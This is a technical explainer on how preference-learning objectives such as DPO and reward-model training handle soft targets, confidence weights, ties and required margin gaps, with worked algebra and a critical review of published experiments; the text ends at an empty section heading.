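When the annotator is a language model, the developer can read a probability from its output. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked a model which of two responses was better, took the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. Language models often favour a response because of its position, especially smaller models, so the researchers asked again with the order reversed and averaged:

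t = ½ × (probability of A when A comes first + probability of A when B comes first)

They trained a reward model on these soft labels with cross-entropy.

Averaging probabilities removes only part of the position bias. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) shows that if position adds a constant to each option's log-odds, averaging the log-probabilities over both orders cancels it exactly. Suppose an unbiased judge would give A 80%, and position adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The judge then gives A 97% in one order and 35% in the other. Averaging these probabilities gives 66%, or a target margin of 0.66 in log-odds, while averaging the log-odds gives the correct margin of 1.39. Real position bias may not be constant, and then neither average is exact.

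Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that soft labels from a judge's token probabilities gave "much better results" than hard labels, and suggests this may be because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. But when the judge reasoned step by step, the reasoning usually stated which response was better, so the probability of the final token was close to 0 or 1. Restricting the targets to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and restricting them to between 40% and 60% helped more. With the narrower range, no target margin can exceed 0.41, and almost every comparison gets the same degree of smoothing. Averaging the verdicts from several chains of reasoning would preserve the differences between pairs, but would take more compute.

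### Ratings of single responses

Some judges rate each response separately. Margin matching preference optimization, or MMPO, which Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, turns two ratings into a target:

t = sigmoid(gamma × (rating(A) − rating(B)))

The best margin equals the log-odds of this target, which are gamma times the rating gap, so gamma converts rating points into units of margin. Cho and colleagues treated 2 to the power of a GPT-4 rating as a number of votes. Apart from the imaginary votes, this is MMPO with gamma set to log 2, or 0.69.

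Kim and colleagues tuned gamma for validation accuracy. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 10, they used 1.1 for models with about 7 billion parameters and 2.2 for one with 2 billion. A one-point gap therefore became a target of 0.75 for the larger models and 0.90 for the smaller one. Since the ratings were the same, at least one of these targets cannot be the share of people who would prefer the higher-rated response. A developer who wants that share should fit gamma to human votes. Large gaps also push targets so close to 1 that they are effectively hard labels. On Reddit data, where gamma was 0.3 for the larger model, a gap of 52 votes gives a target margin of 15.6, which is a probability of almost 1.

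On MT-bench, where GPT-4 scores a model's conversations out of 10, Gemma 7B scored 7.53 with MMPO and 7.40 with DPO after training on UltraFeedback. After training on Reddit votes, it scored 7.23 and 6.49, respectively. But DPO reached 7.08 on the Reddit data when the researchers dropped every comparison with a gap of five votes or less, so much of MMPO's advantage there probably came from reducing the influence of near-ties. The researchers reported whichever checkpoint scored best on MT-bench, which makes the small difference on UltraFeedback hard to interpret. MMPO improved calibration more clearly, reducing the expected calibration error (the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy) from 0.198 to 0.097 on older human preference data.

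A judge may also give a spread of ratings instead of a single one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds a reward model that assigns a probability to each possible rating, and calculates the chance that one response's rating exceeds the other's. For a target, the developer must also divide the ties:

t = P(rating(A) > rating(B)) + ½ × P(rating(A) = rating(B))

Suppose A gets 4 or 5 with equal probability and B gets 3 or 5 with equal probability. If the ratings are independent, A wins half the time and ties a quarter of the time, so counting a tie as half a win gives t = 0.625. The paper interprets a wide spread as uncertainty and several separate peaks as disagreement between annotators, but reducing the ratings to a single number t loses this distinction.

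### Calibrating automated raters

An AI judge's probabilities need checking against people's. Pavlovic and colleagues had people relabel images that each blended two digits. The original labels came from a model's probabilities, and the most common human answer differed from them for about a third of the images.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two judges, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to state the share of a population that would prefer one response over another. They simulated the population by having Gemini-2.5-Flash vote on each pair as randomly chosen personas. They tested two training methods, each with a budget of 50,000 votes. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and trained the judge to output the vote share. For reinforcement learning, they collected one vote y, equal to 0 or 1, on each of 50,000 pairs and rewarded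 a stated probability p with 1 − (p − y)². The expected reward is highest when p equals the true share, so one vote per pair is enough for training.

They tested the judges on 1,000 other pairs with ten simulated votes each. The table shows the mean squared error against the vote share, the expected calibration error, and how often the verdict stayed the same when the responses swapped places. Each cell gives Gemma's result first, then Qwen's.

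| Method | Squared error | Calibration error | Same verdict after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.116 / 0.178 | 0.129 / 0.210 | 80% / 65% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 / 0.117 | 0.083 / 0.153 | 80% / 65% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 / 0.114 | 0.097 / 0.134 | 84% / 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.076 / 0.089 | 0.088 / 0.102 | 89% / 90% |

Even a perfect judge would have a squared error of up to 0.025, because ten votes give only an estimate of the true share. Temperature scaling divides the judge's log-odds by one fitted constant. This is the same as the correction for stated confidence, with a equal to the inverse of that constant. The method takes little compute, and for Gemma it gave the lowest calibration error of the four. Its main weakness is that it does not correct position bias.

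Li and colleagues conclude that many pairs with one vote each are better value than few pairs with ten. That may be right, but the two arms also differed in training method, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of reinforcement learning. On 1,000 pairs with three human labels each, the Gemma judge trained by reinforcement learning agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This test against real people measures only whether the judge picks the more popular response, not whether 70% of people prefer a response when the judge gives it a 70% probability.

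### How errors in the target reach the margin

The best margin is log(t / (1 − t)), and its slope with respect to t is

1 / (t × (1 − t))

The slope is 4 at t = 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99, so the same small error in the target has a much larger effect near 0 and 1. The table shows how adding 0.02 to four correct targets changes the best margin and the policy's odds in DPO with beta = 0.1.

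| Correct target | Target used | Error in the margin | Extra factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.08 | ×2.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.10 | ×2.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.25 | ×12 |
| 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.12 | ×72,000 |

These are the errors at the optimum, and training may stop well before reaching it. At any given margin, the gradient multiplier t − sigmoid(d) is off by exactly 0.02 in every row, so all four errors have the same effect early in training. A developer who trains for longer can limit the errors by capping the targets at, say, 0.95, which keeps every target margin below 2.95.

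### Three meanings of a target of 0.7

Suppose a dataset gives the carpet question a target of 0.7. This could mean that 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, or that each person is unsure and would pick A 70% of the time. It could also mean that everyone agrees which answer is better, but the developer or AI judge estimating the target is unsure which one it is and gives A a 70% probability.

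The loss is the same in all three cases. Let s be the true probability that a vote goes to A. For a divided population and for unsure individuals, s is 0.7. For an unsure estimator, s is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The expected loss is linear in s, so averaging over the estimator's uncertainty gives the loss for s = 0.7 again. The gradients and the best margin, 0.85, are therefore also the same. Training on the targets alone cannot distinguish the three cases, but asking more people can. In the table, we assume that people do not remember their earlier answer.

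| Meaning of 0.7 | Same person agrees with themselves | Two people agree | Effect of more votes on t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided population | 100% | 58% | stays near 0.7 |
| Unsure individuals | 58% | 58% | stays near 0.7 |
| Unsure estimator | 100% | 100% | moves to 0 or 1 |

A split vote may reflect careless answers as well as real disagreement. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) models chatbot users who sometimes click at random. If 60% of clicks favour A, it could be that 60% of people prefer A and everyone pays attention, or that everyone prefers A but only 20% of clicks are attentive and the rest are random. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as a few dozen expert labels.

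The source of a target suggests what it means, but often ambiguously. A raw vote share describes a population but doesn't distinguish annotators who firmly disagree from annotators who waver. A smoothed share also reflects the developer's own uncertainty, since three votes out of three become 0.8 only because there are so few votes. On one of their datasets, Halpern and colleagues counted the choices of several reward models as annotators' votes, so the vote shares measure how much the models differ and not necessarily how much people do.

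The distinction matters when the rest of the data is informative. Suppose a reward model has learned from many similar comparisons that people prefer concise answers, and gives A a margin of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Training on a new target of 0.7 will lower that margin towards 0.85. This is justified if seventy out of a hundred people chose A, but if the 0.7 comes from an AI judge that is bad at assessing cleaning advice, it makes a good prediction worse.

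## What a confidence weight does to the objective

A developer who doubts a judgement can also leave the label alone and reduce its influence. The confidence weight w multiplies the whole loss of one comparison:

weighted loss = w × [−t log sigmoid(d) − (1 − t) log(1 − sigmoid(d))]

It multiplies the gradient as well:

gradient multiplier = w × (t − sigmoid(d))

For any positive w, the derivative is zero where sigmoid(d) equals t, as before. A comparison with a target of 0.8 has a best margin of 1.39 whether its weight is 1 or 0.01. With a hard label, there is still no finite optimum. If the developer records A as the winner of the carpet question and gives the pair a weight of 0.2, the loss is still lowest when the model is certain that people prefer A.

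### When a fixed weight matters

A fixed weight matters only when something, usually the other comparisons, keeps a comparison from reaching its own optimum. Suppose a model cannot tell two pairs apart and so gives both the same margin, and the first response won in one pair and lost in the other. With equal weights, the best margin is 0. If the pair it lost has a weight of 0.2 and the pair it won has a weight of 1, the best probability is 1/1.2, or 0.83, and the best margin is log 5, or 1.61. In general, the best shared probability is the weighted average of the targets.

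Limited training has a similar effect. After 1,000 gradient steps of size 0.1 directly on the margin, starting from zero with a hard label, the margin is about 4.6 with a weight of 1 and about 2.9 with a weight of 0.2. The margins differ because the comparison with the lower weight needs five times as many steps to reach the same margin. Late in training, the gap stays close to log 5 while both margins keep growing, so the weight's relative effect shrinks as training continues.

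Regularisation makes the difference in margins permanent, because the best margin then depends on the confidence weight w. With a penalty of 0.05 × d² on the margin d, the best margin for a hard label is 1.63 at w = 1 and 0.67 at w = 0.2. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters at every step, has roughly the same effect. Beta in DPO also comes from a penalty, but it is already part of the margin, so changing w does not change the margin at which the DPO loss is lowest.

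### Normalisation and effective sample size

Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies the gradient by ten, which in plain gradient descent is the same as a tenfold learning rate. If the weights average 0.3, the weighted run trains at less than a third of the speed of an unweighted baseline, so comparing the two mixes the effect of confidence with that of a lower learning rate. Dividing all weights by their dataset average avoids this. The problem is smaller with Adam and RMSProp, which divide each step by a running measure of the gradient's size, so a constant factor mostly cancels.

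Dividing by the total weight of each batch is riskier. In a batch of one, it cancels the weight, and a small batch of low-confidence comparisons can move the model as far as a small batch of high-confidence ones.

Some weights need normalising because of their units. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on comparisons between its own solutions to routing and packing problems, where a computer can calculate each solution's exact reward. It weights each comparison by 1 + lambda × (reward gap / average gap in the batch). Dividing by the average gap removes the reward's units, but the weights average 1 + lambda, so with lambda at 1 the total weight is twice that of unweighted training.

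Unequal weights also make a dataset effectively smaller. If the gradients of n comparisons are independent and equally noisy, their weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

If half of 1,000 comparisons have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of 0.2, the weights sum to 600 and their squares sum to 520, so the effective sample size is 600² / 520, or about 692. If the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the effective sample size is 75% of the actual number of comparisons.

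The loss of precision from confidence weights is not worth it if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the labels are sampled from it, because with enough data, maximizing the unweighted likelihood already makes the best possible use of the labels. Weights can help when those assumptions fail, for instance when labeling mistakes are more common on close pairs, or when the model cannot fit every pair and the developer cares most about the clear ones.

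### Weights that follow from the likelihood

Weighting a pair by its number of independent votes follows directly from the likelihood. For m independent votes, the negative log-likelihood is m times the soft-target loss with the vote share as the target. The pair therefore counts m times, just as the carpet question counts five times when each vote has its own row. Correlated votes call for a smaller weight. If any two votes have correlation rho, m votes carry as much information about the vote share as m / (1 + (m − 1) × rho) independent ones. At rho = 0.5, a hundred votes are equivalent to 1.98 independent votes and five votes to about 1.7, so weighting by the raw count would give the larger panel far too much weight.

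A weight that corrects for how the developer sampled the data has a similar justification. If the dataset contains twice as many coding questions as it should, weighting each one by half restores the balance. But counting a hesitant vote as a fifth of a vote doesn't follow from the likelihood. Weights based on stated confidence, reward gaps or agreement are heuristics, and only experiments can justify them.

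### When the weight depends on the vote

So far the weight belonged to the pair. If each annotator's own confidence sets the weight, it can differ between people who chose A and people who chose B, and then the optimum moves. Let p be the probability of a vote for A, w1 the average weight of votes for A, and w0 the average weight of votes for B. The expected loss is

−w1 × p × log sigmoid(d) − w0 × (1 − p) × log(1 − sigmoid(d))

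Setting its derivative to zero gives

sigmoid(d) = w1 p / (w1 p + w0 (1 − p))

or, in terms of the margin,

d = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(w1 / w0)

Suppose the three people who prefer A on the carpet question have a slight preference and set a confidence slider to 0.2, while the two who prefer B are keen on chemistry and set it to 0.8. With these values as weights, the target becomes 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or 0.27. The best margin changes from 0.41 to −0.98, so the model learns to score B above A even though most people preferred A.

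Turning the same answers into soft targets gives a milder result. A slider value of 0.2 for A becomes a target of 0.6, and 0.8 for B becomes 0.1, so the five targets average 0.4. Weighting all five votes by the pair's average confidence, 0.44, leaves the target at 0.6. A model meant to predict votes should output 0.6, but a developer who wants strong feelings to count for more may prefer one of the other values.

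The shift can also be systematic. If annotators are 1.5 times as confident when they pick the longer response, weighting by confidence adds log(1.5), or 0.41, to the longer response's margin in every pair. For two responses of equal quality, the model would then predict a 60% chance that the longer one is preferred.

### The missing pull towards zero

A popular weight for a pair with target t, where t is at least one half, is 2t − 1. It is 0 for an even split and 1 for a certain winner. Splitting the soft-target loss in two shows how this weight differs from a soft target:

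soft-target loss = (2t − 1) × [−log sigmoid(d)] + (1 − t) × [−log sigmoid(d) − log sigmoid(−d)]

The first part is the hard-label loss with a weight of 2t − 1. The second bracket is a symmetric penalty with its minimum at d = 0. Its gradient, 2 × sigmoid(d) − 1, pulls the margin towards zero. A target of 0.8 can be read as a certain win 60% of the time and a fair coin toss the other 40%. Weighting keeps the certain wins but drops the coin tosses, which are the only part of the loss that limits the margin.

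The table compares the gradient multipliers for t = 0.8:

| Margin d | Soft target of 0.8 | Hard label, weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.39 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2.20 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| 4.60 | −0.19 | 0.01 |

At a margin of zero, the two gradients are equal for any target t, because t − 0.5 is half of 2t − 1. DPO usually starts with every margin at zero, so the first step is the same under both methods, and they differ only as the margins grow. In a short run or at a low learning rate, the two methods can therefore look identical.

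Zhang and colleagues tried their weights with and without such a penalty on the routing problems. With the penalty, both orderings of a pair get a weight of 1, and the better ordering gets an extra g, which is lambda times the normalised reward gap. The best margin is then log(1 + g). With lambda at 1, a gap three times the average gives a margin of 1.39, the same as a target of 0.8. Without the penalty, the best margin is infinite even for a tiny gap. On a problem with 100 locations, the best solutions were equally good in both versions, but the average quality of the solutions rose more smoothly with the penalty. That fits the algebra, although the evidence comes from training curves on a task very different from language.

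Multiplying the margin by 2t − 1 inside the sigmoid, as geometric DPO (GDPO) does, gives a different loss again.

### Ties

Soft targets and confidence weights differ most for a tie. A target of 0.5 leaves only the symmetric penalty, so training pulls the two scores together. A weight of 2t − 1 is zero when t = 0.5, so the pair drops out of the loss and its margin depends only on the rest of the data. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) describes the same choice in sports ratings, where some systems ignore draws and others count them as half a win. It notes that neither approach gives a way to predict a draw, and recommends giving draws their own probability.

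Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, did this for DPO with two models from the statistics of the 1960s and 1970s. In the Rao-Kupper model, people declare a tie when the difference is too small for them to notice:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(d − alpha)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−d − alpha)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, with nu controlling how common ties are:

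P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2 nu e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2 nu e^(−d/2) × P(A wins)

The researchers set alpha to log 3 and nu to 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. In both models the loss for a tie is lowest at a margin of zero, so training still pulls tied responses together, but with a different strength. The loss for a win changes too:

| | Win, d = 0 | Win, d = 2.20 | Tie, d = 0 | Tie, d = 2.20 |
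|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, tie as t = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Davidson | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The Davidson model with nu = 1 turns out to be a familiar loss in disguise. Its denominator is a perfect square, (1 + e^(−d/2))², which gives

loss for a win = −2 log sigmoid(d/2)

loss for a tie = −log sigmoid(d/2) − log sigmoid(−d/2) − log 2

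Apart from the constant, this is the soft-target loss with ties labeled 0.5, beta halved, and a weight of 2 on every pair. For other values of nu, the loss does not reduce to the soft-target loss in this way.

The treatment of ties also affects the target and margin that a set of votes implies. Suppose three people out of ten prefer A, two prefer B and five see no difference. Counting ties as half a win gives a target of 0.55 and a margin of 0.20. Discarding them gives 0.6 and 0.41. The Davidson model also gives a margin of 0.41 if nu is fitted to these ten votes, because the ratio of its two winning probabilities is always e^d. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) discusses an old objection to this property, that frequent draws are themselves evidence that two players are close. The objection also applies to responses. Using a single nu for the whole dataset partly addresses it, because an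 unusual number of ties on one pair then affects that pair's margin.

Chen and colleagues built the ties for their experiments automatically. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the training pairs were ties. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a DPO model, then took the pair with the smallest margin for each post as a tie. For plain DPO, they gave the ties hard labels, with the marginally better response as the winner.

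The table gives the best BLEURT score for Chinese-to-English translation and, for summaries, the win rate against human-written ones at a fairly small distance from the reference model. The KL divergence from the reference model is in brackets. The table leaves out one DPO translation run that scored higher by producing long, repetitive text.

| Training | Translation score (KL) | Summary win rate (KL) |
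|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 63.7% (10.0) |
| DPO, ties as hard labels | 66.6 (18.2) | 57.4% (17.2) |
| Rao-Kupper, with ties | 67.1 (11.7) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| Davidson, with ties | 67.1 (13.3) | 67.6% (12.6) |

Hard labels on ties hurt performance. The tie models matched the translation quality of DPO trained on clear pairs while staying much closer to the reference model. The evidence on summaries is weaker. Each win rate is based on 256 summaries, so it is uncertain by about three points, and at larger distances from the reference model, DPO trained on clear pairs and the Davidson version both peaked at 71.5%.

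Chen and colleagues' Davidson runs are almost exactly DPO with a target of 0.5 for ties, at half the stated beta, though they don't call it that. They used RMSProp, which mostly cancels the factor of 2. So their results support soft targets for ties about as much as they support a separate tie model.

They also tested a model trained only on clear pairs, with ties discarded and beta at 0.1. On new translation pairs of nearly equal quality, its margins had a standard deviation of 13.2, so for most of these pairs it was almost certain that one translation was better. Training with ties reduced the standard deviation to 2.0 for the Davidson version and 1.3 for Rao-Kupper.

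### Weighting by a small model's confidence

The most extensive test of the weight 2t − 1 comes from Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. Their method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO), uses a small language model as the annotator. They gave the small model a scalar output and trained it as a reward model on 30% of the human labels. It then labelled the other 70%, choosing the response with the higher score and assigning the weight

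w = 2 × (sigmoid(score gap) − 0.5)

The confidence weight is 2t − 1, where t = sigmoid(score gap). A larger model was then trained on these labels with a weighted version of DPO, IPO or robust DPO.

The annotators were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the larger models had up to 14 billion parameters. The data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (HH-RLHF), Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback. The main measure was how often a separate reward model scored a model's response higher after preference training than before. The table shows averages over the three datasets for the largest models. "Earlier method" means DPO with unweighted labels from a small model.

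| Loss and model | Human labels | Earlier method | CW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, OPT-13B | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| DPO, Qwen-14B | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| IPO, OPT-13B | 58.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| IPO, Qwen-14B | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Robust DPO, OPT-13B | 56.3% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Robust DPO, Qwen-14B | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |

CW-PO has the best average in every row, and also when GPT-4 is the judge. But each figure comes from a single training run, and scores on three separate parts of the test set typically differed by two to four points.

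A bigger problem with reading the last two columns as a test of weighting is that the two methods also use different annotators. The earlier method trains its small annotator with DPO, and that annotator agreed with people 55% of the time on average, compared with 65% for CW-PO's, which is trained as a reward model. Better labels could explain much of the gain.

A comparison of four weight formulas isolates the effect of the weights better. On HH-RLHF and its two subsets, with Qwen models, a weight of 2t − 1 averaged 72.7%. Using t, which runs only from 0.5 to 1, gave 69.4%. Using the raw score gap, capped at 1, gave 68.4%, and using a fifth of the gap, also capped at 1, gave 70.1%. The researchers trained with a variant of Adam, so differences in the weights' average size should matter little. The result suggests that giving near-ties weights close to zero helps, though the same doubt about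 single runs applies.

In a separate filtering experiment, Afzali and colleagues kept only the comparisons on which the small annotator was most confident and trained without weights. Keeping the top 30% instead of all comparisons raised the average from 66.7% to 70.0% for OPT-1.3B and from 60.8% to 66.9% for Qwen-7B. They also report that weighting beats filtering, for example by 75.2% to 71.3% for Qwen-7B on HH-RLHF. That comparison is doubtful, because the human-label baseline for this model and dataset is 71.1% in the weighting results and 61.8% in the filtering results. Something else about the two set-ups must have differed, and it shifted the baseline by 9.3 points, more than the 3.9-point gap between weighting and filtering.

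The main claim is that CW-PO with 20% of the human labels beats DPO with all of them, but their scores of 70.3% and 69.7% are too close to show which is better.

A weight between 0 and 1 can still be badly calibrated, though the paper calls its weight "well-calibrated" because it lies in that range. If the annotator's probabilities were calibrated, t would average about 0.65, the annotator's accuracy, and the weights would average about 0.3. The annotator is a small model, and training it for five passes on hard labels may well have made it more confident than that. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to get away with not paying taxes, and the annotator gives a weight of 0.9999 to its preference for the response "You can download it from your browser."

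Weights also cannot compensate for an annotator that cannot judge the responses reliably. When the larger model generated new responses during training and the small annotator judged them, CW-PO scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF, compared with 56.3% for the unweighted version and 85.3% for DPO with a dedicated reward model.

Afzali and colleagues did not test sigmoid(score gap) as a soft target, which would use the same information and keep the pull towards zero. Their results therefore do not show whether weighting is the better way to use a small model's confidence.

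### Weighting by annotator reliability

With several human votes per pair, a developer can estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this called RGPO, which assumes that each pair has a hidden true answer (A, B or a tie). Each annotator has a three-by-three table that lists, for each possible true answer, the probability that the annotator gives each of the three answers.

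The estimation alternates between two steps until the numbers settle:

1. For each pair, multiply the overall frequency of each true answer by the probabilities of the votes that the annotators gave, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives a probability for each true answer.
2. For each annotator, recompute the table by counting how often they gave each answer, using the probabilities from the first step as fractional counts. Update the overall frequencies in the same way.

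An annotator's reliability q is the probability that they answer correctly, averaged over the three possible true answers. The most probable answer becomes the label, and pairs whose most probable answer is a tie are dropped from the dataset.

The weight comes from a separate calculation. RGPO sets aside votes for a tie, adds up the reliabilities on each side and divides by their total to get a share P for A. It then measures agreement with the entropy in bits:

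s = 1 + P log2 P + (1 − P) log2 (1 − P)

w = ½ × (tanh(s / lambda) + 1)

With lambda at 1, the default, these weights are mild. The table shows them for five equally reliable annotators:

| Votes | 2t − 1 | s | RGPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The label and the weight can contradict each other. Ignore ties and suppose that an annotator who is right 90% of the time picks A, while two who are right 60% of the time pick B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the odds for A are 9 × (2/3)², or 4 to 1, so the label is A with a probability of 80%. But the reliability shares are 43% for A and 57% for B, so s is nearly zero and the pair gets almost the lowest possible weight. Using the 80% directly, as a soft target or as a weight of 0.6, would be more consistent. (A scheme that gave negative weights to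 annotators who are usually wrong would reverse their labels, which is a correction for errors and no longer a confidence weight.)

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs judged by 227 annotators, and tested each part of the method separately. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are automated benchmarks that compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 models, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

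| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| New labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Weights without the reliability estimates made no clear difference. Most of the gain came from the new labels, which also led to more pairs being removed as ties, 29% of the dataset instead of 12%. Adding weights to the new labels raised the score by about one more point, which is within the noise for 500 Arena-Hard questions and one random seed. The paper attributes the shorter training times partly to the weights, but weighting a pair doesn't reduce computation. Time per pass and the number of pairs both fell by 19%.

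RGPO's gains were larger with SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model, but only the DPO experiments tested the labels and weights separately. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, had no annotator identities, so RGPO estimated reliability for each position in the list of votes instead of for each person.

Unlike in CW-PO, the milder weights worked better here. Using s directly, which almost discards a three-to-two vote, gave 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, no better than plain DPO, while the mild weights gave 38.3%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the unscaled weights were too small overall and weakened training, as a lower learning rate would, though an optimiser like Adam would cancel most of this effect. Another possibility is that a close human vote still contains useful information, whereas a small model's near-tie is mostly a guess.

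Annotators' self-reported confidence helped little. In MultiPref, annotators marked 69% of judgements "absolutely confident". Removing the 4% with the lowest confidence raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2% but slightly lowered the raw AlpacaEval win rate.

All of this depends on each pair having one true answer. Reliability here means agreement with the answers inferred from all the votes, so an annotator with unusual but consistent tastes looks the same as a careless one. If the two people who chose B on the carpet question regularly prefer answers that explain the chemistry, and most annotators do not, RGPO will rate them as unreliable and give less weight to every vote they cast.

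## Putting preference strength inside the sigmoid

A developer who knows how strong a preference is can also modify the hard-label loss by subtracting a number from the margin or scaling the margin before applying the sigmoid. Neither change has the same effect as a soft target or a fixed weight.

### Subtracting a required gap

The first change subtracts a gap g, which depends on the comparison:

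loss = −log sigmoid(d − g)

Meta used this loss for the reward models in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators chose a response and then graded it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta assigned each grade a gap, larger for stronger preferences. The gaps improved the helpfulness reward model's accuracy, especially on pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart.

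Differentiating gives

gradient multiplier = 1 − sigmoid(d − g)

This multiplier is positive at every margin, so the loss has no finite optimum. When d reaches g, the multiplier is still 0.5, so training keeps increasing the margin past g. A small gap therefore does not train the model to score two responses as close in quality. With a gap of zero, Meta's loss is the ordinary hard-label loss.

Writing the loss in its other form shows what the gap does:

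loss = log(1 + e^g × e^(−d))

At large margins this is approximately e^g × e^(−d), which is e^g times the plain loss. When the model is badly wrong, the multiplier is close to 1 with or without a gap. So a gap acts like a weight that grows from about 1 to e^g (about 20 for a gap of 3) as the model gets the comparison right. After long training, the margin ends up about g higher than it would under the plain loss.

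Gaps also change what the model predicts when votes conflict. Suppose the developer enters the five carpet votes as five rows, each with a gap in favour of its own winner. The best margin is then finite, because the rows oppose each other, but it is too large:

| Gap on every vote | Best margin | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 68% |
| 3 | 2.32 | 91% |

A developer who trains with gaps should not read sigmoid(d) as a forecast of the vote.

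Combining a gap with a soft target gives a finite optimum even for a single row. Replacing d with d − g in the soft-target loss moves the best margin to

d = g + log(t / (1 − t))

With t = 0.9 and g = 1, the best margin is 3.20. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tested gaps and soft labels on comparisons with strong preferences. Gaps alone helped only slightly, soft labels kept the training loss from falling too quickly, and combining the two was particularly effective. This fits the algebra, since the best margin is finite only with the soft label.

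Meta later dropped the gap because its benefit diminished as the dataset grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that using preference strength has not become standard practice and that most developers reduce graded answers to a winner and a loser.

### The same gap in DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) applies the gap to DPO and gives it a probabilistic meaning. If a person perceives each response's reward plus Gumbel noise, the probability that the winner's perceived lead exceeds g is sigmoid(d − g). The loss is the negative log of this probability.

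The required gap suits an annotator who says that A is "at least this much better", but "slightly better" also means that the lead is not large. If that answer means a perceived lead between 0 and 1, its probability is sigmoid(d) − sigmoid(d − 1), which is highest at d = 0.5. A loss that used both limits would therefore have a finite optimum, but the required gap uses only the lower one.

In their experiments, Amini and colleagues calculated the gap from the two responses' scores:

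g = alpha × log(winner's score − loser's score)

They mostly set alpha to 1. If s is the difference in scores, the loss is then log(1 + s × e^(−d)), and the multiplier at a margin of zero is s / (1 + s). The "gap" g is log s, which is negative when s is below 1. In an experiment on film reviews, where scores ran from 0 to 2, g could not exceed 0.69, and a pair whose scores differed by 0.1 had a g of −2.30. That pair's starting multiplier was 0.09, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO. The method therefore works largely by reducing the gradient on near-ties.

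Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using many values of beta. They then identified the frontier, the models that no other model beat on both positive sentiment and closeness to the reference. The offset method produced 100% of the frontier with 5,000 training pairs, 66% with 7,500 and 100% with 10,000. In a similar experiment on toxic text, it nearly halved toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it with those amounts but mostly caught up at 10,000.

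Using the logarithm mattered. With it, the review models reached a positive-sentiment score of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4. With the raw score difference as the gap, which is always positive, they reached that score only at a divergence of about 1. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to near-ties.

The evidence from human ratings is weaker. On Reddit summaries, Amini and colleagues calculated the gap from people's quality scores on a seven-point scale and had GPT-4 compare the two methods' summaries. The offset method won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and is uncertain by about five points, so only the 62% stands out from an even split.

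### Strength inside or outside the sigmoid

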